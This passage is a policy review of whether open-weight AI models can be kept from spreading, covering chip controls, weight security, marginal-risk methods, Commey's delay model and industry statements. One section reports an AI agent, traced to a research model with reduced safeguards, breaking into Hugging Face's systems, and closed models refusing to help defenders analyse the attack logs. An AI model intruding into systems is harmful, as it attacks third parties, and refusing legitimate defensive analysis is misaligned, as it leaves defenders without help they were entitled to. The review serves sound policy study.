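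Small models become dangerously capable using less computation than the legal threshold. Hidden models go unnoticed by regulators because they fall below the threshold, because a developer fails to report them properly, or because they come from another country. Augmented models gain abilities after their original training through better prompts, added software or fine-tuning. Kembery cites a 2023 estimate that some of these methods improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would, at less than 1% of the cost.

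Decentralised projects train or run a model on many scattered computers instead of in one large data centre. This could weaken the check that cloud companies provide, since the operators of an anonymous market for spare computing power might refuse to check who their customers are. Kembery admitted that such markets were very small in 2024. Akash, one of them, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Using an open-weight model is the simplest route, because the user doesn't have to train anything.

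The routes reinforce each other. A group could download an open model, improve it with methods published after its release, and run it on rented chips under a false name. Kembery expects regulators to see less, struggle to enforce rules against so many people in so many countries, and be unable to undo mistakes. Kembery also thinks "high water mark" is a better image than "frontier", because old models below that mark can become dangerous when someone finds a new way to improve them. A developer deciding whether to publish a model would therefore have to consider what it might do in a few years, which tests at release cannot fully show.

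The dissertation is more useful as a list of ways control could fail than as evidence that it has failed. Kembery says progress in small models might plateau and treats much of the harm as a possibility. Of the five, open-weight publication was already well established in 2024.

### What arms-control researchers conclude

Pan and Cheng, who study nonproliferation, reached a similar conclusion in *Arms Control Today* in April 2025, soon after the release of DeepSeek's R1. They argue that if a strong model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect its misuse, enforce its guardrails or verify what people use it for. Exporters of sensitive goods try to verify end use by asking who the buyer is and what the goods are for, but a free download involves no sale at which to ask. Pan and Cheng conclude that governance patterned on nuclear verification is "no longer sufficient" for these risks. They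 think traditional controls may still be adequate for nuclear, chemical and biological activities that governments already oversee, but they are concerned about private groups using models that private companies built.

Pan and Cheng propose borrowing from climate policy. A polluting factory harms its neighbours, but the price of its goods doesn't reflect that harm, and Pan and Cheng say AI companies likewise impose security risks on the public. They suggest a global tax that would rise with a model's assessed potential to help with weapons of mass destruction. A developer could lower its tax by adding safeguards, restricting access or paying for work against proliferation. Kembery also concludes that climate change is a better comparison than the bomb, because many people acting separately add small risks that build up.

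Such a tax might influence what companies publish, since a government can tax developers it can identify. But it would do little about models that are already public, because someone running a free copy in private would have no reason to declare it. Pan and Cheng's proposal is therefore compatible with the view that models cannot be controlled once they are published. They also acknowledge that the risk may be hard to quantify, which would be necessary to set the tax.

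The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is more open to the possibility of control. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes AI as relying on a vast, decentralised ecosystem of software, hardware and talent, with many points that malicious groups could exploit. It announced a project to map these points, with case studies on armed drones and open-source language models, and then evaluate how well existing nonproliferation and export controls could adapt. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, November 2026) examines the growing risks of open-source AI spreading among malicious non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, and why policy has not kept pace. That lag does not show that control is impossible, since governments may have been slow, and UNIDIR's project still aims to produce workable recommendations.

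### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

People who agree that nobody can take back a published model disagree about what to do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sorts models into tiers and concludes that developers should not publish the weights of models in the highest tier. It would leave the lower two tiers open to preserve benefits such as private use, independent research and less dependence on a few companies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* makes the more modest point that irreversibility makes every precaution before release more important. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* (2026) calls for opening models only when there is credible evidence that their risks can be mitigated, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

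Others conclude that restriction is pointless. According to Toner, many open-source advocates argue that stopping the spread of dangerous models would be draconian and wouldn't even work, so nobody should try. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can keep competitors from catching up for a while, but it would rather governments relied on technical standards and existing regulators than on anything like the nuclear system. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that nobody could control a technology that gets "more than a hundred times cheaper to do in half a decade".

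People who agree that published models cannot be controlled can still disagree about whether to keep a dangerous model private. Keeping it private helps only if the ability then stays scarce for long enough to be useful, and is pointless only if someone else would soon publish an equivalent or if the delay has no value. The dispute is therefore largely about how long a delay would last and what people could do with it.

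Toner supports delaying open releases so that society can prepare, which she calls using the "adaptation buffer". She criticises opponents of nonproliferation who stop at "it wouldn't work", because the danger remains and needs some other answer. Kembery finds Clark's statement too deterministic, since unsafe abilities would spread through many separate decisions that people could make differently. Kembery's rule of thumb is to move quickly when a step is reversible and to slow down or pause when it might do irreversible harm. A company following this rule would readily offer a powerful model through its own service but hesitate to publish the weights.

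Kembery's reply is persuasive for a model that one company holds today and could choose not to publish. Clark's claim becomes stronger over five or ten years, if costs keep falling and more developers can build equally capable models.

### Where the argument is weaker

The case against control is strongest for weights that people have already downloaded. Unreleased weights are easier to control because they belong to companies that a government can find and question. It can require tests before publication or forbid publication, and a thief has to break in to copy the weights. Transformer reports that developers decide whether to release a model solely on their own judgement, with no shared standards. Governments haven't imposed a rule, but they may still be able to.

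Partial measures can also matter when weights leak. In an example Kembery borrows from the study of how information spreads, a single leak of a dangerous file reaches about 3,900 more people after five rounds if each new recipient passes it to five others, but only five more if each passes it to one. Moderation by websites could therefore give defenders some time after a leak that only a few people know about. It would help much less after an official release, when everyone can download the model from the same well-known page.

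A model also isn't dangerous just because nobody can recall it. Nobody can recall a published translation model either, and few people would want to. To show that a release is a mistake, someone has to show that the model helps attackers do serious harm that they could not do as easily without it. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers find it hard to track where open models go and what people do with them, which makes it equally difficult to prove that a past release caused harm or that it caused none.

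## The view that the spread of dangerous models can still be limited

Supporters of nonproliferation accept that nobody can recall a published model. They want governments to act earlier, while a few companies still control the chips and the weights and decide what to publish. Most would leave ordinary open-weight models alone and try to keep only the most dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals.

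### Chips, weights and safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a detailed version of this plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rival powers to deter each other from seeking AI dominance, since each could sabotage the other's data centres. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so the plan is to limit what they can obtain.

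Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with good records could skip this step if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would compare the chips in a data centre with its declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips stayed there between visits. Officials would also check that chips declared obsolete were no longer in use, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

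The chips could do some of this checking themselves. A chip can estimate its position from the time signals take to arrive from several known places. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. The chip could then shut down if it was in a prohibited location. Another design would require chips to renew a cryptographic permit regularly, so a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

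Some proponents of limits justify focusing on chips by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train a model and its benchmark scores. This is a good reason to think a group with few chips can't train a leading model, but a weaker reason to think it couldn't run one that someone else had published, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

The plan therefore covers the weights as well. AI companies would give access only to staff who need it, vet employees, and watch for insiders who might leak a model out of conviction. These measures are meant to stop well-funded terrorist groups. Keeping out a superpower's spies as well could take years, and American companies would lose many of their Chinese researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than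 letting a rival superpower steal it, because terrorists would get it too. They propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

For models that people use through a company's service, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and answers, and checking the identity of researchers who need answers about hazardous biology. Governments would test these safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing could keep up with the technology, and would instead presume a developer partly responsible when someone uses its model to cause major harm. Filters and identity checks work only while the developer hosts the model, which is another reason the plan depends so heavily on the agreement on publication.

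### Why rivals might cooperate

The United States worked with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms out of self-preservation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American Nunn–Lugar programme helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the United States has the same interest in China knowing where its own AI chips are, since neither country gains if terrorists get them.

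American and Chinese experts also see a common interest. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan, one of the participants, points out that American and Chinese laboratories build the vast majority of the top models. He proposes shared guidelines on cyber, chemical and biological requests, so that attackers can't just pick the less restrictive country's systems. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse models, and to set up a hotline in case a terrorist group disguises an attack on one country as the work of the other.

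The Chinese contributors support cooperation but want it to be narrow. Qi Haotian would start with specific dangers, such as AI-enabled intrusions into banks and hospitals, and warns that broad restrictions could hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng thinks an agreement between the two powers is necessary but far from sufficient, because AI spreads faster than any earlier strategic technology, and he would extend it through the United Nations. The American scholar Michael O'Hanlon is more doubtful because computers and biology laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier. He expects controls to work only if the major powers stop using the same technologies against each other.

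In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The two countries had also agreed to alert each other to serious incidents, though Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails. Sharing test methods could make it easier to agree later on limits on publishing models, but it doesn't require either country to hold back a model.

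### Holding back only the dangerous models

The narrower version of nonproliferation would withhold a model's weights only if tests showed that the model crossed a danger threshold. Tse and colleagues use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, including those involving biology and cyberattacks, and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for stronger precautions. To judge the risk, they consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would let them do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Under this approach, a model too dangerous to publish today might become acceptable after defences improve.

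Some Chinese scholars have proposed similar rules, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). At a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would register basic open-source technology with regulators. Frontier technology would go through a security assessment and be subject to export controls, and the technology most important to national security would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publishing any model that could help someone make components of chemical or biological weapons. None of this is law yet, but Cheung and Wang think tiered rules are gaining support.

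*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls for the United States to ban models that fail a safety assessment. Critics reply that only law-abiding companies would obey the ban. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, answers that people download model weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies like Amazon, and American law can regulate both kinds of company. He compares the ban to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals keep their guns.

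The comparison with guns is only partly convincing, because everyone who finds a single surviving copy of a model can copy it, whereas smugglers have to get each gun across the border. Still, a ban would probably deter casual users, and anyone who wanted to run a very large model would need hardware that few people own.

### Dario Amodei's statement

In July 2026, reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions. Anthropic, which sells closed models, was the most prominent company not to sign, and critics accused it of trying to shield its business from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

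Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities.

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build better models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may make this second danger worse, because safeguards are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw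 a release. But he sees no point in stopping American businesses from using open-weight models, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

Amodei supports three other measures. He thinks the United States should refuse to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger one's outputs. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo safety testing before release. He says the testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because doing so is in its interest too.

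A testing requirement would have little force unless a developer had to fix a model that failed or keep its weights private. For a few models, Amodei's proposal could therefore come close to a ban on publication. The measures may also conflict, because China has less reason to join a testing system led by a country that is trying to keep it behind.

Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences against it would take years. He wants rigorous testing to settle such questions. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but they can't easily show how fast the world would produce and distribute a vaccine.

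### The decision to publish as a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step that everyone who wants a technology must take and that few parties control. For nuclear weapons, it is producing enriched uranium or plutonium. For open-weight models at the frontier, it is the developer's decision to publish. A terrorist group can't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so it has to wait for a developer to release a model unless it steals one.

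The release of dangerous models is easier to control when there are fewer developers. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of holding back a dangerous model, the chance that all of them do so is about 35% with ten developers and 73% with three. A law that binds every developer in a country could improve the odds further.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the Chinese government could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights. He infers that officials did not see recent releases such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 as unacceptable risks. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests, or a demonstration that AI can help create a dangerous pathogen, might change their minds. Because the best open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones,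 officials may also expect new dangers to appear in the United States first, leaving them time to block a release. That would work only if the danger became obvious within those six months, and planning an attack might take longer.

In July 2026 Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Companies also sometimes keep models closed for their own reasons. Alibaba did not release the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series openly, which Webster attributes to business strategy, but it went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

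This chokepoint widens over time because falling costs let more companies build and publish models with a given capability. Controlling the decision to publish can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but probably not prevent it.

### What a delay is worth

A delay can be useful even if the ability is certain to spread, because defenders can use the time to repair software or develop vaccines. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that the value of a delay depends on who has to wait. In it, each group finds an adequate substitute for a withheld AI model at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it has found one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

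Commey's baseline rates for obtaining a substitute for a withheld model are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, 61% of the adversaries would have a substitute but only 50% of the defenders, because defenders are less able to steal or copy a model. Withholding would therefore handicap defenders more than the most capable attackers. It would also keep the capability from nearly all opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get it. The rates are assumptions, not measurements, but the result suggests that nonproliferation works best against poorly equipped attackers.

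A developer could also give selected defenders early access before publishing. They benefit from the head start only if they finish their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a constant rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the early-access period lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

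Suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and adversaries find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate. A three-month head start succeeds about 35% of the time, and a one-year head start about 64%. Keeping the model private forever would raise the success rate only to 68%, because some adversaries would find a substitute first. If the defence takes three years on average, as a vaccine might, a one-year head start succeeds only about 19% of the time. A short delay is therefore much more promising for software repairs than for biology, where Amodei's worry is greatest.

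### What one defector can undo

Export controls may buy time, but Just Security, a law and policy forum, considers them unlikely to succeed once open-weight releases and developer networks have spread innovation around the world. On the day Amodei's statement appeared, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI uploaded the weights of Kimi K3, a model nearly as capable as the leading American models. Moonshot broke no agreement, but the release showed that American restraint alone could achieve little.

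An agreement needs almost every capable developer to take part, because a single developer that publishes a dangerous model makes it available to everyone. The NPT could survive North Korea's departure because other countries still had to build their own bombs.

The best approach is probably to forbid very little. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese developers publish models to attract users, and the government supports them partly to make up for a shortage of computing power and to help domestic chipmakers. None of these goals requires a model that can help someone make a virus. MacCarthy would add pressure by letting models into the American market only if they met US safety rules. But even a short list of forbidden abilities could be a burden if developers can't remove a dangerous skill without making the model worse at ordinary work.

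### How intrusive enforcement could become

The controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would already be intrusive for the AI industry. They include cameras in data centres, chips that can shut themselves down, looser legal limits on background checks, and permission for the government to share information about dismissed employees it considers high security risks. Most of the public would hardly notice these measures, since they apply to large data centres and a few companies.

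Toner's warning about freedom would apply later, if governments still tried to control the same ability once it could run on a laptop. Nonproliferation is easier to defend as a temporary policy, with an agreement in advance to end it before the ability can run on a laptop.

### Power in a few hands

If only a few companies are allowed to hold the most capable models, those companies decide who can use them and at what price, and they can see what users ask. According to Commey, the possible harms of keeping models closed include surveillance, dependence, exclusion, political capture and the failure of a service that many people rely on. Tse and colleagues say a major benefit of open weights is that people outside a few powerful countries and laboratories can develop, test and govern AI.

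Governments also worry about depending on foreign AI companies. Chinese scholars cited by Cheung and Wang note that a foreign company can cut off access to a closed model at any time, whereas a country that has a model's weights can keep running it. Countries with no leading AI developer have even more reason to worry, because an agreement between the United States and China could leave them dependent on both. The NPT offered states without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for not acquiring weapons, and an AI agreement would probably need a similar offer.

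Critics also have reason to be suspicious when a company that sells closed models calls for rules on open ones. But commercial interest can't explain all the support for thresholds, since Z.AI publishes its own weights and still helped write a framework with red lines.

A narrow threshold would limit the concentration of power at first, because most open models would fall below it. But the threshold would stay at a fixed level of capability while ordinary models keep improving. If skill in biology or hacking rises along with general ability, more models will cross the threshold each year, and the models people are still allowed to publish will fall further behind those that companies sell. To avoid this, developers would have to learn how to remove dangerous abilities without damaging the rest of the model, or defences would have to improve enough for governments to raise the threshold.

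## The view that open release adds little danger

Many defenders of open release accept that a published model can help someone do harm. They ask how much danger the release adds, since the same person already has a search engine, textbooks and every model published before. If it adds hardly any, withholding the model deprives ordinary users of a lot and protects almost nobody.

### Measuring what a release adds

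Researchers call the danger that open release adds its marginal risk. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, described marginal risk as the critical question about open models and found little evidence either way. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step method for assessing it. They adapted the method from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect.

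The analyst first names a specific threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding a flaw in software and writing malware call for separate analysis. The second step is to establish how much risk exists without open models, and the third is to identify what already protects people, such as spam filters or criminal law. The fourth is to look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk. The fifth is to judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and the sixth is to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

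The danger added by an open release is the risk with the release minus the risk without it, but it is hard to know what would have happened without it. An analyst might compare an open model with web search, with older open models, or with a closed model that people use through a company's service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed model is safe, since its safeguards fail too.

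A review of seven earlier studies of misuse, on threats from phishing to biological weapons, found that six had left out part of the analysis. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls a study from MIT a "cautionary tale" because it drew conclusions about open models without comparing them with closed models or web search. A chatbot's correct description of a dangerous virus is less alarming if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

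Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research was too limited to say how large the marginal risk was for most threats. Their conclusion therefore doesn't show that open models are safe, or that the risk is high.

### Two releases compared

Before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that dangerous biology requires. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. Anyone able to run a large model could therefore already get this kind of help, so on this measure the release added little.

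The release may have given new capability to people with less hardware. The model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and needs a server with many such chips. A model can also still be dangerous when others match its abilities. The best models on this test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

For open image generators, however, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk, with documented victims of fake sexual images made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared the fine-tuned version, people with no skill could use it. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, while companies with closed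 image generators can at least block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop open models from spreading, and favoured action against versions made to produce such images and against sites that distribute them.

Kapoor and colleagues reached a different conclusion about software that finds security flaws. Attackers had used automated tools to find flaws for years, and defenders could run the same tools on their own systems, to which they have better access. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model this way, so they judged the marginal risk to be low. They said this judgement depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on improvements in models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence.

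The second assumption looks weaker now. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser and could combine several flaws into an attack by itself. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. *Model Panic*, a paper arguing for openness from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, reports that within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same software by running older open-weight models in parallel. The paper concludes that restricting Mythos did not restrict the capability.

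If R Street is right, publishing Mythos would have added less danger than its reputation suggested. But both firms are specialists, and they searched software in which Mythos had already found flaws. An amateur starting from nothing would probably have gained much more from Mythos than from a public model. So whether a public model is equal to Mythos can depend on who is using it.

### What people gain from open weights

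The case for openness also rests on benefits, some of which are hard to get any other way. A bank or hospital can fine-tune an open model on confidential records without sending them to another company. People can run an open model where the internet is unreliable, or adapt it to a language that large developers neglect. They can also decide what the model should and shouldn't say, a choice that the developer of a closed model makes for everyone.

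Researchers need the weights for much of the work on how models function internally, since a company's service returns only the model's answers. Open models also stay available, because anyone can keep a copy. Companies regularly retire closed models, and nobody outside can then repeat experiments that used them. Tse and colleagues add that testers with the weights can attack a model using the same tools that a criminal would. But finding out where a model's bias came from usually requires the training data as well, which most developers keep private.

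The hosting site Hugging Face provides the best recent example of defensive use. In July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with leading closed models, but these refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves, so the evidence also stayed inside the company.

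Commey, who describes the incident, cautions that nobody ran a matched comparison, and Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. A company could also solve this problem without openly releasing a model, by giving verified defenders an emergency mode with fewer refusals. But a defender under attack can't wait long for permission, and it doesn't need permission to use a model on its own machines.

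Another benefit of open models is competition. Meta reported that developers could run its Llama 3.1 405B for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Open models also let different companies build on different systems, so a single flaw is less likely to affect all of them. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that openness does much to reduce concentration among chipmakers and cloud companies, and note that hardly anyone has measured the economic gains.

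For poorer countries, downloading a model may be the only realistic way to have one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count that found public cloud centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offer the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. But many poorer countries also lack the hardware to run the largest open models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, so a small hospital would have to use a smaller model or rent access.

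These benefits, like the risks, depend on what is already public. If an equally capable model is available, a new release adds little risk, but it may also add little privacy, research or competition. Defenders who dismiss a release's dangers because similar models exist can't easily credit it with all the benefits of openness. The case for release is strongest when a model offers ordinary users something new, such as lower cost or support for a neglected language, without giving attackers a new ability.

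### The letter from industry

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Microsoft's letter of 24 July 2026, sets out the case for openness on behalf of more than 200 organisations. Anthropic did not sign it, but the signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, IBM, Palantir and SpaceX, along with Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and many start-ups and investors.

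The signatories asked American policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to pay for shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They wanted the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", which they said would weaken competition or drive innovation abroad. They also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique. They preferred targeted legal and commercial remedies against anyone who unlawfully extracts value from a closed model to broad limits on distillation.

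The letter describes the risks of open models as "real and distinct" and accepts that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Outsiders can examine an open model and help fix its weaknesses, as programmers do with open-source software.

That argument is reasonable for cybersecurity, the only kind of attack the letter discusses. Thousands of extra people examining the model would help much less against biological or chemical weapons. The comparison with open-source software is also imperfect, because a programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but nobody can find and delete the part of a model's weights that would help a poisoner.

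Many signatories also have something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to them. Google and OpenAI signed even though they sell access to their own closed models. Commercial interests don't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic has its own on the other side. The word "premature" leaves the signatories room to accept restrictions later, though they give no test for when that would be.

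### Where restricted use might go

Restrictions could also backfire. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that limiting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards places with less oversight. Some would use unapproved tools in secret, and others would turn to providers outside Western regulation. Countries would also become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

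Gomes cites several pieces of evidence. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million models, and free programs made it easy to run compressed versions of them on home computers.

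This shows that people get around restrictions, but it is weaker evidence that restricting open models reduces oversight. The Gartner survey covered public AI services that employers had banned, not government limits on what developers may publish. Someone who runs an open model on a private computer is already unsupervised. Restrictions reduce oversight only if they drive people away from a monitored service, for example when a company leaves an American cloud provider for an unregulated one abroad.

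R Street similarly says the American order that took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days in June 2026 helped Chinese developers of cheap open models. It says users go elsewhere whenever American models become less reliable. That is plausible, but R Street gives no figures for how many switched.

Gomes's conclusion is milder than the paper's title suggests. Gomes accepts that licences, export controls and limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and argues only that displacement may cancel out the gain if governments offer no alternative to what they restrict. Gomes would let weights circulate and put the controls in the chips that run them, under an international body somewhat like the IAEA. Much of the proposal depends on chips that can verify how people use them, and computers already in service would lack this feature for years.

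### Who gains from a release

Commey's mathematical model helps to separate these arguments. Its estimates of how fast each group would find a substitute for a withheld model can also show whom a release would help. Suppose the capability is worth q to a group, which finds substitutes at rate λ. After t years, an immediate release has added:

q × e^(−λt)

The value a release adds for a group is the value of the capability multiplied by the chance that the group would still lack it without the release. If the capability is worth 1 to everyone, then under Commey's baseline rates a release has added 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50 for defenders after one year. Defenders gain more because they would have had more trouble finding a substitute. Opportunistic attackers would have had even more trouble, so they gain nearly the full 1.

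Adversaries can also gain more than defenders from a release if the model is more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (λ = 2 against 0.5), but the capability is worth five times as much to them. After a year, the release has added 0.68 for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders.

The full model compares four policies. A developer can keep the AI model on its own service, give selected defenders early access before publishing, publish immediately with safeguards, or publish with almost none. Commey adds up the benefits and harms of each policy over time, giving later years less weight, and subtracts a one-off penalty for releases that nobody can reverse. Commey assumes that the groups find substitutes independently of each other, and that a substitute is either good enough or useless. Sophisticated attackers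 can remove the safeguards, but the safeguards deter many casual attackers.

With the baseline numbers, giving defenders early access before publishing the model scored best, at −1.07. Publishing it immediately with safeguards scored −1.11, keeping it closed scored −1.46, and publishing it with almost no safeguards scored −1.96. The best period of early access was 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as advice because it is close to the two-year maximum set in the analysis.

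Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and publication with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. The best policy ended with public weights in more than four-fifths of the combinations.

These percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions and are not probabilities. When Commey widened the ranges, the share for keeping the model closed rose to 32.3%, almost level with immediate publication with safeguards. The results also varied greatly with the amount of casual misuse. Closed access came out best in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for misuse, but 38.2% in the highest. Nobody has measured how many casual attackers a public release would create, and trials of how much models help novices give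 only part of the answer.

The model also takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input. Someone who believed that a release had even a small chance of starting a pandemic would enter a much larger irreversible harm than Commey did, and the result would clearly favor closed access. The model therefore supports open release for capabilities that can do only limited harm and that defenders can use quickly. For biology, it mostly shows which numbers people would have to agree on before they could use it to choose between open and closed access.

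Developers' incentives may not lead them to the best policy. A company that sells access to a closed model can profit from keeping it closed even when this protects nobody. Publishing the weights may help a company win users and undercut a rival while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

### Precautions that depend on the frontier

The framework Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is the most practical attempt to build marginal risk into release decisions. Because nobody can recall an open model, they ask developers to judge each one by what a capable attacker could turn it into. Developers should therefore try to tamper with their own models before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

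How much further they should go depends on how the model compares with the best closed ones. A model more capable than any closed model needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that roughly matches the best closed models needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance. For a model well below that level, Tse and colleagues think simpler tests and community self-regulation are enough.

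The results place a model in one of three zones. If the model is green, developers can publish its weights with ordinary documentation. If it is yellow, they restrict the release or make it gradual, perhaps giving approved researchers access first. If it is red, they suspend the release and evaluate the model again.

Z.AI, which helped to write the framework, did something like this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It cited the risk of misuse and let approved security partners test the model in controlled settings before offering wider access through its own service. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This resembles Commey's policy of early access for defenders and shows that a company can publish its weights without giving everyone the model on the first day. These steps remain voluntary, though, so a developer in a hurry could skip all of them.

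A more basic weakness of comparing a model with the frontier is that the capability an attacker needs stays fixed as the frontier advances. Suppose a model that matches the frontier today can guide a novice through making a pathogen. In two years, a model with the same ability might qualify for the lightest checks. The framework's red lines are meant to catch such a model, since they don't depend on what competitors have built, but they would have to override the comparison whenever the two conflicted.

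### How small additions add up

Bengio and colleagues raise a related objection to judging releases by marginal risk, which is that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in total risk even if the risk added by each one looks acceptable. Tse and colleagues accept the point and want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

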